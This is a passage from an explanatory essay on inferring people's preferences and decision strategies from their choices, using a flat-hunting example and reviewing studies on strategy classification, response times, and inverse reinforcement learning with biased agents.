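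The choices also narrow down the person's utility function. Rent must have the largest weight, and G must have a higher weighted total than C and D, which requires 2w₂ + w₃ > w₁ and 4w₁ > 2w₂ + 3w₃. About a sixth of all possible weightings meet these conditions, including the true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This reasoning depends on weighted adding being free of errors. If it sometimes makes errors, as in the logit model, it alone could produce all three choices.

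### From strategies to utility

Seror's method recovers procedures rather than utility functions. Its rules assume that people prefer more money to less, but nothing about how a particular person trades one thing off against another. Among the strategies for choosing flats, only equal weighting gives recommendations that don't depend on the person's trade-offs. An observer can't work out in advance what weighted adding or the lexicographic strategy recommends, because that depends on the attribute weights the observer is trying to infer.

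The observer could list many versions of weighted adding, each with its own attribute weights. With three attributes and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 versions, which would require at least 65 menus with the same features. Some versions would also duplicate other strategies. For example, weighted adding with all the weight on rent differs from the lexicographic strategy with rent first only when flats tie on rent, so the observer could not separate the two using menus without such ties.

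Even Seror's rules for gambles don't always separate strategy from taste. A person using minimax chooses the gamble with the better worst payoff, which can look like extreme risk aversion. The rules based on regret and contrasts are harder to interpret as tastes for particular gambles, because a person using them evaluates each gamble by comparing it with the other one.

Both methods also require a correct list of strategies. If people using the lexicographic strategy sometimes misread the rent and choose G, the observer can no longer conclude that at least 10% used weighted adding. Extra menus may reveal a missing strategy, as in the example with three rules, but not if it always leads to the same choices as one already on the list.

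## Finding out which strategy a person used

An observer who knows that 20% of a population uses weighted adding still can't tell whether a particular flat hunter used it when choosing B. Psychologists have developed methods for assigning strategies to individuals, mostly in inference tasks, where the experimenter states how reliable each cue is, so the observer knows the weights and only has to find the strategy. Some methods use only choices, while others also use plans, search records, spoken reports or response times.

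### Strategies with an error rate

In 2003, Bröder and Schiffer proposed a widely used method for inferring a person's strategy from their choices. *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) explains it with a task in which people choose between two products, A and B, after hearing from four advisers who are right 80%, 70%, 60% and 55% of the time. The weighted adding strategy weights each adviser by how far their accuracy exceeds the 50% expected by chance, giving weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

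The table shows what each strategy picks for three types of item. The last column gives made-up results for one person who saw ten items of each type.

| Type | Advisers for A | Advisers for B | Take-the-best | Equal weighting | Weighted adding | Times the person chose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 70%, 60% | 55% | A | A | A | 9 |
| 2 | 80%, 70% | 60%, 55% | A | Tie | A | 8 |
| 3 | 80% | 70%, 60%, 55% | A | B | B | 3 |

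Type 1 items can't help classify anyone, because a person using any of the three strategies would choose A. Only type 2 items separate equal weighting from weighted adding, and only type 3 items separate take-the-best from weighted adding.

The method assumes that a person uses one strategy throughout and departs from it with the same probability, ε, on every item. If n of N choices match the strategy, the probability of those choices is

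(1 − ε)ⁿ·ε^(N − n)

and the best estimate of ε is the share of choices that don't match. Where a strategy produces a tie, the person guesses, so each choice has a probability of one half.

| Strategy | Matching choices | Estimated ε | Probability of the choices (× 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 20 of 30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Equal weighting | 16 of 20, plus 10 ties | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| Weighted adding | 24 of 30 | 0.20 | 30.2 |

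The person's choices are about 7 times as probable under weighted adding as under equal weighting, and about 59 times as probable as under take-the-best, so the observer classifies the person as a user of weighted adding. Counting matches would have given both weighted adding and equal weighting 80%, because the count ignores the items on which equal weighting produces a tie. On those items the person chose A eight times out of ten, which someone guessing would rarely do. Hilbig and Moshagen (2014) warn that match rates are often uninformative about strategies, mostly because the strategies' predictions overlap. In Bröder and Schiffer's simulations, the likelihood method misclassified fewer than 20% of cases when the error rate was at most 25%.

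Even a clear classification doesn't show that someone ignored information. If a person privately gives the best adviser a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.30, weighted adding picks A on all three item types, as take-the-best does. Glöckner therefore treats the share of people classified as using take-the-best or equal weighting as an upper limit on the share who actually use them.

### Error or a change of strategy

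Someone whose choices match a strategy 80% of the time may be making errors the rest of the time, or may be using another strategy. Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, developed a way to compare these explanations. They fit each strategy with an error rate of at most 3%, and again with a rate of at most 20%. They also fit mixtures, in which the person makes no errors but draws a strategy at random for each choice.

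Their illustration uses two pairs of options. Take-the-best picks the first option in both pairs, and equal weighting picks the second in both. Weighted adding picks the second option in pair 1 and the first in pair 2. The table shows what three kinds of people would do.

| Explanation | First option chosen, pair 1 | First option chosen, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best with 15% errors | 85% | 85% |
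| Take-the-best 85% of the time, equal weighting 15% | 85% | 85% |
| Take-the-best 50% of the time, weighted adding 50% | 50% | 100% |

No number of choices between these pairs can separate the person who makes errors from the one who occasionally uses equal weighting. Davis-Stober and Brown decide such cases with a score called normalized maximum likelihood:

score = (best-fit probability of the observed choices) / (sum of the best-fit probabilities of all possible sets of choices)

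An explanation that could have fitted almost any set of choices has a large denominator and so a low score. A mixture of strategies can fit more sets of choices than a single strategy with few errors can, so the score here favours the explanation that the person used one strategy and occasionally made errors. Preferring the simpler explanation is reasonable, but the person may still have switched strategies.

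The half-and-half mixture is easier to detect because errors that are equally common for every pair could not make someone inconsistent about one pair and perfectly consistent about the other. But real errors tend to be more common when two options are close in value, so the person may be inconsistent about pair 1 only because it is the harder choice. Davis-Stober and Brown note that an observer could give each pair its own error rate, but they did not include this version in their comparisons.

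Davis-Stober and Brown applied their method to the eight students whose circular choices Tversky reported in 1969. Tversky's intransitive strategy, with a high error rate, best fitted the choices of two students. A mixture of two strategies best fitted the other six, who sometimes took the gamble with the better chance of winning and sometimes the one with the larger prize. Each strategy in the mixture is transitive by itself, so much of the apparent intransitivity may have come from switching. But Davis-Stober and Brown considered only one intransitive strategy and let only the transitive ones mix, which favours their conclusion somewhat. Other researchers, using Bayesian tests that did not consider mixtures, found support for Tversky's reading of the same data.

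The classification can also depend on the scoring method. Heck (2017) classified 104 people using deterministic and probabilistic versions of several strategies. Normalized maximum likelihood assigned 46% of them to deterministic weighted adding and 32% to the probabilistic version, while the Bayes factor assigned 32% and 46%, respectively. Both methods put 78% of people in weighted adding, so the choice of method changed the inferred noise but not the inferred strategy.

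### Dating a switch

A mixture shows how often a person uses each strategy but not when they switched, because it doesn't take into account the order of the choices. In 2019, Lee, Gluck and Walsh published a Bayesian method for detecting switches, which Lee and Gluck (2021) extended in *Modeling Strategy Switches in Multi-attribute Decision Making*. The method uses spike-and-slab priors, which put a lump of probability on one exact possibility, such as no switch, and spread the rest over the alternatives. The observer therefore infers a switch only if the choices are hard to explain without one.

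A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a person has two strategies that disagree on every item, makes errors on 10% of items, and has a 5% chance of switching between one item and the next. The person follows one strategy for a long time, then makes k choices in a row that fit the other, then goes back. The odds that the person switched and switched back, rather than making k errors, are

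(0.9/0.1)ᵏ × (0.05/0.95)²

| Odd choices in a row | Odds in favour of a switch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 18 |

One or two odd choices look like errors, but four in a row look like a switch in strategy. If the same four choices were scattered through the session, the observer would treat each one as an error.

In practice the observer doesn't know the 5% in advance. Lee and Gluck jointly estimate each person's and the group's tendency to switch, so data from the others help when one person's data are sparse. They also estimate how likely people are to switch from each strategy to each of the others. They demonstrated the method on data from five earlier experiments with different designs and sets of strategies.

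A date for the switch would help someone studying the flat hunter, because they could compare it with the time of the agent's call. But the method needs many choices in which the strategies lead to different options, both before and after the switch, and few people choose between flats that often.

### Asking for a plan

An observer can learn more from each decision by asking what the person would have done in other circumstances. Kagan, Leider and Sahin (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making*, did this for problems that involve a series of decisions, such as when to stop searching. Their participants stated a plan for different situations instead of responding only to the one that arose.

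Suppose someone selling a bicycle will receive up to three offers, each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and must answer each before seeing the next. A seller who maximises the expected price accepts a first offer above $62.50, a second above $50, and any third offer. A seller who satisfices with a standard of $50 accepts the first or second offer if it is above $50 and otherwise takes the last. The two sellers act differently only if the first offer falls between $50 and $62.50, which happens in one sale out of eight. Asking sellers for the lowest first offer they would accept distinguishes the two strategies immediately.

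Kagan and colleagues also used maximum likelihood instead of counting matching decisions. Together, the two changes raised the proportion of people with a uniquely identifiable strategy by up to a third. The people they studied were often more willing to accept an offer than they would have been under the best policy. In search and stopping problems, they also responded less to the current situation and the time remaining than in problems without a stopping decision. In an example about subscription prices, a firm that ignored its customers' actual decision rules could lose up to 54% of its profit.

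Ebert and Voigt (2023) collected people's complete plans for taking a risk up to five times. Their design allowed hundreds of plans, but most people's plans resembled a few familiar ones, such as stopping after a certain loss or a certain gain. Most people planned to continue while winning and stop when losing. If someone with that plan wins every round, their choices don't show that they would have stopped when losing.

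Asking for a plan could change what people do. *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, a survey of 29 experimental comparisons, found no difference between planned and direct responses in 16 of them, a difference in 4 and mixed results in 9. For example, people punished others less when they planned their responses. Kagan and colleagues found that the format of the question also matters, because people adopted different policies when they entered a numerical threshold than when they chose from a menu.

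A written plan may also reflect a different strategy from the one the person would use under time pressure. Someone writing down what they would do if an agent were waiting on the phone is not in a hurry, so the plan may come from weighted adding even if they would compare only rents during the actual call.

### Search records and spoken reports

Process data, such as the Mouselab records described earlier, can separate strategies that lead to the same choice, but they show what people looked at, not how they combined it. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, found that how often people looked up a piece of information depended mainly on how similar the options were, and was at most weakly related to the weight they gave that information. Someone who keeps checking the rents of two flats may therefore just find the flats hard to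 tell apart. Glöckner adds that opening boxes one at a time can change the strategy, because it prevents people from seeing all the information at once and deciding intuitively.

People can describe how they combined the information, but psychologists disagree about how far to trust these descriptions. Some doubt that people have any access to their own reasoning, and one group found that people asked to recall their thoughts left out some steps and invented others. In *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008) tested such descriptions by using them to predict choices.

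In the first experiment, 37 engineering students made 30 imaginary purchases, each time picking one of four real mobile phones. Each student first named the attributes that mattered, then clicked on a screen to reveal them for each phone. Afterwards, an experimenter helped the student turn the strategy into exact instructions, with cutoffs and weights where needed. One student's instructions were to drop every phone without text messaging and a vibrating alert, take the cheapest of the rest, and break ties by size. The students earned one Swiss franc for each choice that their instructions reproduced.

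The researchers could use the instructions of 31 students. The table shows how well these and other strategies predicted the students' choices.

| Strategy used for prediction | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The student's own description | 73% |
| Best-fitting standard strategy for each student | 66% |
| Weighted adding, with six sets of weights | 55–57% |
| Take-the-best, in five versions | 47–51% |
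| Other students' descriptions | 34% |
| Random choice | 25% |

The students knew something about their own choices that other people's descriptions did not capture. The comparison with standard strategies is less fair, because the researchers derived those strategies only from each student's ranking of the attributes, while the students could specify cutoffs and their own scores for qualities such as colour. The researchers also paid students for instructions that reproduced their choices, whether or not the students had followed those instructions when choosing.

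The search records give some reason to doubt that the students followed their stated cutoffs. A student who did so would have had no reason to look at a phone again once it had failed one. But in two thirds of the trials, students looked up at least one more fact about a phone that had already failed. They may have been curious, or they may have worked out the cutoffs only when the experimenter asked.

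In a second experiment, the descriptions predicted 67% of choices. People's inconsistency limits how high this figure could go. When they saw the same set of four phones again, they made the same choice only 73% of the time. If they picked a favourite equally reliably from every set and otherwise chose evenly among the other three phones, they picked the favourite about 85% of the time, which is the most that even a perfect description of their favourites could predict.

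Reisen and colleagues also found that 22 of the 31 students in the first experiment combined elimination with adding, typically by dropping some phones and then scoring the rest. If an observer listed only pure strategies, the list would omit what most of the students did. Spoken reports can reveal such combinations, which the observer can then test against choices.

### Response times

The time a person takes can also separate strategies that pick the same option. With take-the-best, a choice takes longer if the most reliable advisers don't favour either product, because the person has to consult others. With weighted adding, the person consults every adviser every time, so the steps and the predicted time stay the same. Glöckner combines this evidence in a single likelihood:

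L = L(choices) × L(response times) × L(confidence ratings)

The multiplication assumes that the three measures are independent once the strategy is known. In simulations, the method separated strategies well if they differed enough in the times and confidence they produced. Bröder and Newell report that, in tasks that required people to recall the cues, those whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer when the strategy needed more cues. This supports the view that they stopped at the first decisive cue.

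*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) instead uses response times to infer preferences directly from inconsistent choices. In its model, the difference in utility between two options fluctuates around its true value. The person picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment, and decides faster when the difference is larger.

An observer using this model can infer preferences from choices only by assuming something about the fluctuations. In one example, a person whose attitude to risk varies chooses between a certain $1 and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. The person takes the certain dollar 60% of the time, but the gamble has the higher average utility because the person's preference is stronger when they choose the gamble than when they choose the dollar. An observer who assumed symmetric fluctuations would wrongly conclude that the dollar has the higher average utility.

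Suppose the person picks x with probability p and y with probability 1 − p, and let Fₓ(t) and Fᵧ(t) be the shares of those choices made within time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the person likes x at least as much as y if

p·Fₓ(t) ≥ (1 − p)·Fᵧ(t) for every t

In words, for any length of time, the person chooses x within that time at least as often as y. Since larger differences in utility lead to quicker choices, differences above any given size must favour x at least as often as they favour y. The average difference must then favour x or be zero. The observer doesn't need to know how fast a given difference leads to a choice, only that larger differences lead to faster choices.

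In the example with the $20 gamble, the condition holds for neither option. The person takes the certain dollar more often overall, but the fastest choices are all for the gamble. The test is therefore inconclusive, which is better than identifying the wrong option. The test always identifies the preferred option if the fluctuations are symmetric, as in the logit model. It also does so for the drift-diffusion models that psychologists use to explain response times.

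With symmetric fluctuations, an observer can also use response times to rank two options that the person never chose between. If someone picks z over x slowly and z over y quickly, x must be closer to z in utility and therefore better than y. The observer should measure speed by the (1 − p)/p percentile of the times for choosing z, where p is now the probability of choosing z. If the person picks z over x 80% of the time, for example, this is the 25th percentile.

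Strategy switching breaks the link between speed and strength of preference. Suppose the flat hunter chooses between A and B on 100 occasions. In 60 of them the person is in a hurry, compares only rents and takes B within a few seconds. In the other 40 the person weighs everything and takes A after about a minute. Within any time limit, there are more choices of B than of A, so the test indicates that the person prefers B, although A has the higher utility. The choices of B were quick because comparing two rents takes little time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies and alternative decision processes are complications. An observer could avoid this mistake by applying the test only to choices made with the same strategy, but would first have to identify the strategy.

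### One adjustable process

All these methods except the preference test look for separate strategies, but some psychologists argue that people have a single process and adjust it. Newell compares this process to an adjustable spanner, in contrast to a toolbox with a different tool for each job. On this view, a person collects evidence until one option is far enough ahead, and the lead required varies from task to task.

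A single process of this kind can produce the same choices as two different strategies. Suppose a person consults the four advisers from most to least reliable and measures evidence by the logarithm of the odds, which gives weights of 1.39, 0.85, 0.41 and 0.20. On type 3 items, the best adviser favours A and the others favour B. If the person requires a lead of 1, they stop after the best adviser and choose A, as take-the-best does. If they require a lead of 2, they consult all four advisers and choose B, which is ahead by 0.07, as weighted adding does. Such a process could also explain the shifts that Bröder and Newell review.

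Glöckner and colleagues propose a different single process, called parallel constraint satisfaction. They represent advisers and options as points in a network, with a positive link where an adviser favours an option and a negative link where the adviser opposes it. Activation passes back and forth between the points until the network settles, and the person picks the option with the higher activation. The number of rounds needed to settle predicts the response time, and the final gap in activation predicts confidence. A parameter sets how much the advisers' reliability counts.

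In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to choose between shares on the advice of four experts. They told some to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and others to reflect and take their time. The instructions substantially changed how long people took but not the distribution of strategies that best described them. The network model fitted most people in both groups better than take-the-best, equal weighting or weighted adding. But all the information was in view, each expert gave only a plus or a minus, and nobody faced a strict deadline. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people choose when they have no time to read everything.

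Söllner and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2014 by showing people information they had not asked for. Someone using take-the-best should ignore anything beyond the first decisive cue. But among people who appeared to use it, the extra information affected how much more they looked up, what they chose and how confident they were. This is hard to explain if they were strictly following take-the-best, although a person could switch strategies on seeing surprising information.

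Defenders of the toolbox can cite evidence that people seem to use different kinds of strategy in different tasks. In the second experiment by Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, people's searches looked more like the use of a heuristic in difficult problems and more like making trade-offs in easy ones. In *Heuristics Unveiled*, Georgalos and Nabil (2023) reanalysed data from several studies of gambles and compared toolboxes of two to five heuristics with cumulative prospect theory. The share of people best described by a toolbox ranged from 2% to 67% across settings and rose as the choices became more complex. People also seemed to use fewer heuristics in more complex tasks.

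A toolbox can fit noise because it allows so many combinations, and an earlier study found that it predicted new choices worse than expected utility theory did. Georgalos and Nabil reduced this problem with Bayesian estimation. Their results are good evidence that one fixed way of weighing payoffs and probabilities doesn't suit every task. However, they did not test the toolbox against a process with an adjustable threshold, so they did not answer the main objection.

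If the objection is right, the observer has to infer a continuous setting instead of a strategy label. Suppose the flat hunter considers attributes in order of importance, adds up the weighted differences, and stops once one flat is ahead by at least T. Rent puts B ahead of A by 2w₁, or 1.0 if the weight is 0.5. If T is 0.8, the person stops there and takes B, but if T is 1.1, the person goes on to size and location and takes A, which ends up 1.2 ahead.

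Suppose B is a little cheaper, with a rent score of 9 instead of 8. Rent alone now puts B ahead by 1.5, so a person with T at 1.1 stops and takes B, even though A still has the higher weighted total (7.5 to 6.8). An observer who labels strategies would record a switch from weighted adding to the lexicographic strategy, even though the person's T is still 1.1.

A selection rule would then give a value of T for each level of time pressure, instead of a probability for each strategy. An observer who knew T could infer more than one who knew only the strategy's label. If T is 0.8, the choice of B in the original pair shows that the weight on rent is at least 0.4, while the label "lexicographic" shows only that rent ranks first, which allows a weight as low as 0.34. An observer who doesn't know T lacks this advantage, because any weights that put rent first lead to B if T is low enough.

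## Estimating strategy and utility together

An observer who knows neither the person's utility function nor the strategy can estimate both at once, by treating every combination of the two as a hypothesis and asking how probable it makes the observed choices. For someone with utility function U, in a situation with task features f, the probability of a choice is, as before,

P(choice | U, f) = Σₛ P(s | f, U)·P(choice | s, U)

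The first factor is the selection rule, which depends on U through the stakes. Bayes' rule then reverses the reasoning:

P(U, s | choice, f) ∝ P(U)·P(s | f, U)·P(choice | s, U)

Here P(U) is how plausible the observer finds U before seeing the choices, and ∝ means the observer scales the results to add up to 1. Summing over strategies gives the probability of each utility function, and summing over utility functions gives the probability of each strategy.

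Suppose the observer has narrowed the flat hunter's weights on rent, size and location to two candidates that seem equally likely: balanced weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rent-heavy weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The flat hunter then chooses flat B over flat A. Someone using weighted adding would choose A with the balanced weights (7.5 to 6.3) and B with the rent-heavy ones (7.3 to 6.6). Someone using the lexicographic strategy would choose B with either set, because both give rent the most weight. The table assumes that the flat hunter uses one of these two strategies and makes no errors.

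| Probability of lexicographic strategy before the choice | Probability of B with balanced weights | Probability of B with rent-heavy weights | Probability of rent-heavy weights after B | Probability of lexicographic strategy after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

An observer who assumes weighted adding becomes certain of the wrong weights. An observer who knows that the agent was on the phone, and so gives the lexicographic strategy a probability of 0.8, learns very little about the weights (1/1.8 = 0.56, up from 0.5) and a little more about the strategy. The choice is the same in all three rows, so the differences come entirely from the observer's prior beliefs about strategies.

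### Changing the strategy and leaving the wants alone

On a quiet evening, the same person chooses between A and B again and takes A. Someone with rent-heavy weights would take B with either strategy, so the observer can rule those weights out. That leaves balanced weights, and someone with those weights takes B only by comparing rents, so the observer also learns that the person compared rents when hurried. A second hurried choice of B would have raised the probability of the rent-heavy weights only from 0.56 to 0.61.

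Observing the person's choices on a quiet evening helped because the deadline had changed their strategy without changing what they wanted. A task feature like a deadline lets the observer hold preferences fixed while the strategy varies, much as an experimenter would.

The conclusion is less firm if people make errors. Suppose weighted adding follows the logit model with β = 1, and the person uses it 80% of the time on quiet evenings. The two choices then lower the probability of the rent-heavy weights only to 0.32, so those weights remain plausible.

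A longer list of strategies also weakens the conclusion. Suppose the person chooses between A and B many times, taking B in 80% of hurried choices and 20% of calm ones. Someone with balanced weights would produce this pattern by comparing only rents in 80% of hurried choices and 20% of calm ones. But someone with rent-heavy weights could also produce it by using equal weighting, which favours A, in 20% of hurried choices and 80% of calm ones. Observing more choices between A and B would never distinguish the two explanations. The observer can prefer the first only because of outside evidence that people take more shortcuts under pressure. Given that evidence, it would be odd for someone to use the equal-weighting shortcut mainly when calm.

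The deadline might also change what the person wants. Someone who must leave their current home on Friday may care more about rent because a deposit is due at once. If the person always used weighted adding, but with rent-heavy weights when hurried and balanced weights otherwise, they would take B and then A, as before. A website could impose the deadline at random with a countdown, so that similar people face both conditions, but the countdown could still change what they want.

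In *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice*, Swait and Adamowicz (2001) presented an early joint model in which the complexity of a choice determines how likely a consumer is to belong to each of several hidden classes. They interpreted these classes as decision strategies, but they assumed that consumers in every class trade attributes off. A change of strategy in their model is therefore a change of weights, which could also be interpreted as a change of taste, and it is hard to check which interpretation is right. A working paper on this approach, *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, reports that people used several strategies as complexity changed and as they answered more survey questions.

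Even when the deadline doesn't change what a person wants, their choice of strategy can also depend on how much they would lose by using a simpler one. Someone with rent-heavy weights loses nothing by comparing only rents, while someone with balanced weights ends up with a flat worth 1.2 points less. If the person with balanced weights senses this and compares only rents with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, the probability that someone who hurriedly chose B has rent-heavy weights is 0.63. An observer who used one selection rule for both people would estimate it at 0.56.

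### Inferring temptation and false beliefs

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a general framework in which the observer chooses which causes of behaviour to fix in advance and which to learn. Researchers have made this choice in different ways.

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which kinds of flaw a person could have, then inferred the person's utilities, beliefs and degree of each flaw together. Their simulated person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The person may discount hyperbolically, make random errors, or be wrong about which restaurants are open. A hyperbolic discounter is either naive, and expects to want later what they want now, or sophisticated, and foresees their own temptations.

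In one case, a person passes a nearby donut shop on the way to a vegetarian café, then goes into a second branch of the donut shop before reaching the café. Someone who preferred donuts would have gone to the nearer branch. Naive discounting explains the route, but only for certain utilities. Suppose the nearer branch is 4 steps away and the café is 7. After 4 steps towards the café, the second branch is 1 step away and the café is 3. If an outcome t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its utility, the person sets off for the café only if C/8 > D/5, where C and D are the utilities of the café and the donuts. The person then goes into the second branch only if D/2 > C/4. The café's utility must therefore be between 1.6 and 2 times that of the donuts.

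In another case, the person ate donuts on two days out of three and on the remaining day took a long detour around the donut shop to reach the café. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without discounting would favour donuts and treat the café visit as an error. Of 50 people shown the same three routes, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This about even split supports the model's uncertainty more than its slightly higher probability for the café.

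Agreement between the model and human judges doesn't show that either is right, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. They also assume that the observer knows the map and the possible kinds of flaw, and that each person's type stays the same from day to day. The model therefore covers some changes of mind but not changes of strategy. For example, a naive person changes course near the donut shop because the distances have changed, but still decides in the same way.

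People's judgments of others' preferences seem to follow Bayes' rule closely in simpler cases. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, showed 85 students 47 imaginary choices, either between bags of candy or between sets of electric shocks. The students ordered the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked, or could tolerate, one particular item. The researchers predicted the order by applying Bayes' rule to a logit model, without fitting the model to the students' answers. The predicted order's rank correlation with the students' average order was 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks.

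The students took into account how likely a choice was regardless of the chooser's preferences. Almost anyone would take a bag of four candies over a bag with one, so that choice reveals little about how much the chooser likes any of the four. When Jern and colleagues ignored this and scored each choice only by how likely it would be if the chooser liked the item best, the correlation for candy fell to −0.51.

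Replacing the logit formula with two other descriptions of random error barely changed the results for candy (0.97 and 0.96). In all three, the chooser adds up utilities, and every chooser follows the same rule. The study therefore doesn't show whether people allow for shortcuts or strategy switching when they judge others. It also can't show whether the judgments were correct, because the choosers were imaginary.

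### When a known flaw is informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that some flaws make a person's wants easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, provided that the observer knows about the flaws. They simulated people with eight flaws, such as short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control, to compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. In small random decision problems with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight flaws had at least one level at which an observer learned more than from a rational person.

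In one driving example, a simulated driver has one of four possible reward functions and approaches a gap between two cars. A driver who plans 7 steps ahead merges into the gap whichever reward function they have, so the observer learns almost nothing about it. A driver who plans only 3 steps ahead usually merges too, but leaves the road to overtake if they care enough about speed. Watching this driver removes about half of the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward function.

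A choice made with a shortcut can also be informative. Suppose the two candidate weightings of rent, size and location were 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. A person who weighs everything takes A over B with either, so the choice doesn't distinguish the two weightings. A person known to be using the lexicographic strategy takes B with the first and A with the second, so the choice identifies the weighting. In the earlier example, careful weighing distinguished the balanced weights from the rent-heavy ones, but comparing rents did not. An observer who can choose which flats to offer and whether to set a deadline should therefore pick a combination for which the remaining candidate weightings predict different choices.

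Random errors can also help the observer infer utility. Someone who never makes errors chooses A over B every time, which shows only that A is better. If someone who follows the logit model with β = 1 chooses A 77% of the time, the observer can calculate that A's utility is 1.2 higher than B's. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems, behaviour with this kind of error reveals the reward function completely, while perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing. But the observer needs to know the exact choice probabilities, which takes many repeated choices.

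These advantages depend on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every flaw as logit error, its estimate could end up further from the truth than before it saw any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward without noticing a larger one further away, and the observer concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more. A rough model was often enough to avoid this. Observers who knew the kind of flaw but not its strength usually did better than those who assumed logit error, and so did observers who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. This is encouraging for an observer who knows that a deadline favours shortcuts but not by how much, although each simulated person kept a single flaw throughout rather than switching.

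### Learning the flaws from data

An observer who doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect can try to learn it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. The network takes a maze and its rewards as input and produces the person's actions. Once the network is trained, the observer can search for the rewards that would make it produce the observed actions.

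Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem shows that an observer can't infer both a person's strategy and their utility function from choices without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in all similar mazes, and then tried adding each of two other assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes and can use them to learn how the person plans. The second is that the observer knows no rewards but the person is close to optimal. In that case, the observer models the person's planning with a neural network that starts by imitating a perfect planner, and then adjusts it to fit the data.

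They measured success by the share of the maximum reward an assistant would get if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards. Averaged over 12 simulated people, some with systematic flaws and some with random errors as well, the first version achieved 90% and the second 86%. Assuming logit error gave 80%, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67%.

The next table shows results for a simulated person who always acts optimally. The last column gives the share of the person's actions that each method predicted after the maze walls moved.

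| Method | Share of maximum reward | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Network, some rewards known | 87% | 62% |
| Network, starting near optimal | 89% | 64% |
| Network, neither assumption | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planner | 98% | 26% |

The network trained with neither assumption predicted the person's actions best but got the rewards almost completely wrong. The exact planner, which calculates the best route instead of approximating it with a network, did the opposite. Prediction accuracy would therefore have been a poor way to choose between these methods. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers every method's prediction accuracy, but this doesn't explain why the best predictor inferred the rewards least accurately.

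Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a person's flaws is smaller than the loss from the network's approximate planning. Their figures support this only for people who make no random errors. The exact planner beat both versions of the network for all six of these people, five of whom had systematic flaws. But it averaged only 72% over all 12 people, and it achieved 9% for two of the people who made random errors.

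The version with known rewards suggests a way to study the flat hunter. An observer could pay the person to choose flats for an imaginary client with stated weights, sometimes against a deadline, and learn how the person's strategy depends on time. The observer could then apply what they learned to the person's own choices. This would work only if people choose the same way for a client as for themselves, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different flaws in different tasks. A network could learn to switch strategies based on any feature in its input, such as the layout of a maze, but it could not account for a deadline that nobody recorded.

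### Looking further ahead at some moments than at others

The largest application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The method looked ahead a fixed ten steps. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the number of steps change from moment to moment. In their model, the probability of action a in situation x is

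P(a | x) = Σₕ P(h | x)·P(a | h, x)

where h is how many steps ahead the person plans. This is the joint model with planning depths in place of strategies, and the person has the same reward function at every depth. The model allows switching within a person, even in the middle of a task.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road within a 30-second limit, and to 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The researchers first learned the reward function and a way of acting for each depth, then estimated how the mix of depths varied with the situation. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the participant's in episodes not used for fitting.

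| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, planning without a limit | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, changing with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the mix change within an episode added 3.0 points for road crossing, about a third of the total improvement over the standard model, and 4.3 points for the highway, about half of the total. The comparison is fair because the two mixed models have the same number of parameters.

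The improvement in prediction is clearer than any improvement in the inferred rewards. The new model's rewards correlated with the standard model's at about 0.75 for road crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Rewards from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 for road crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for the highway. Allowing for changes in depth therefore altered the inferred rewards little more than retraining the same model did. Kim and colleagues don't treat the learned rewards as the participants' true ones.

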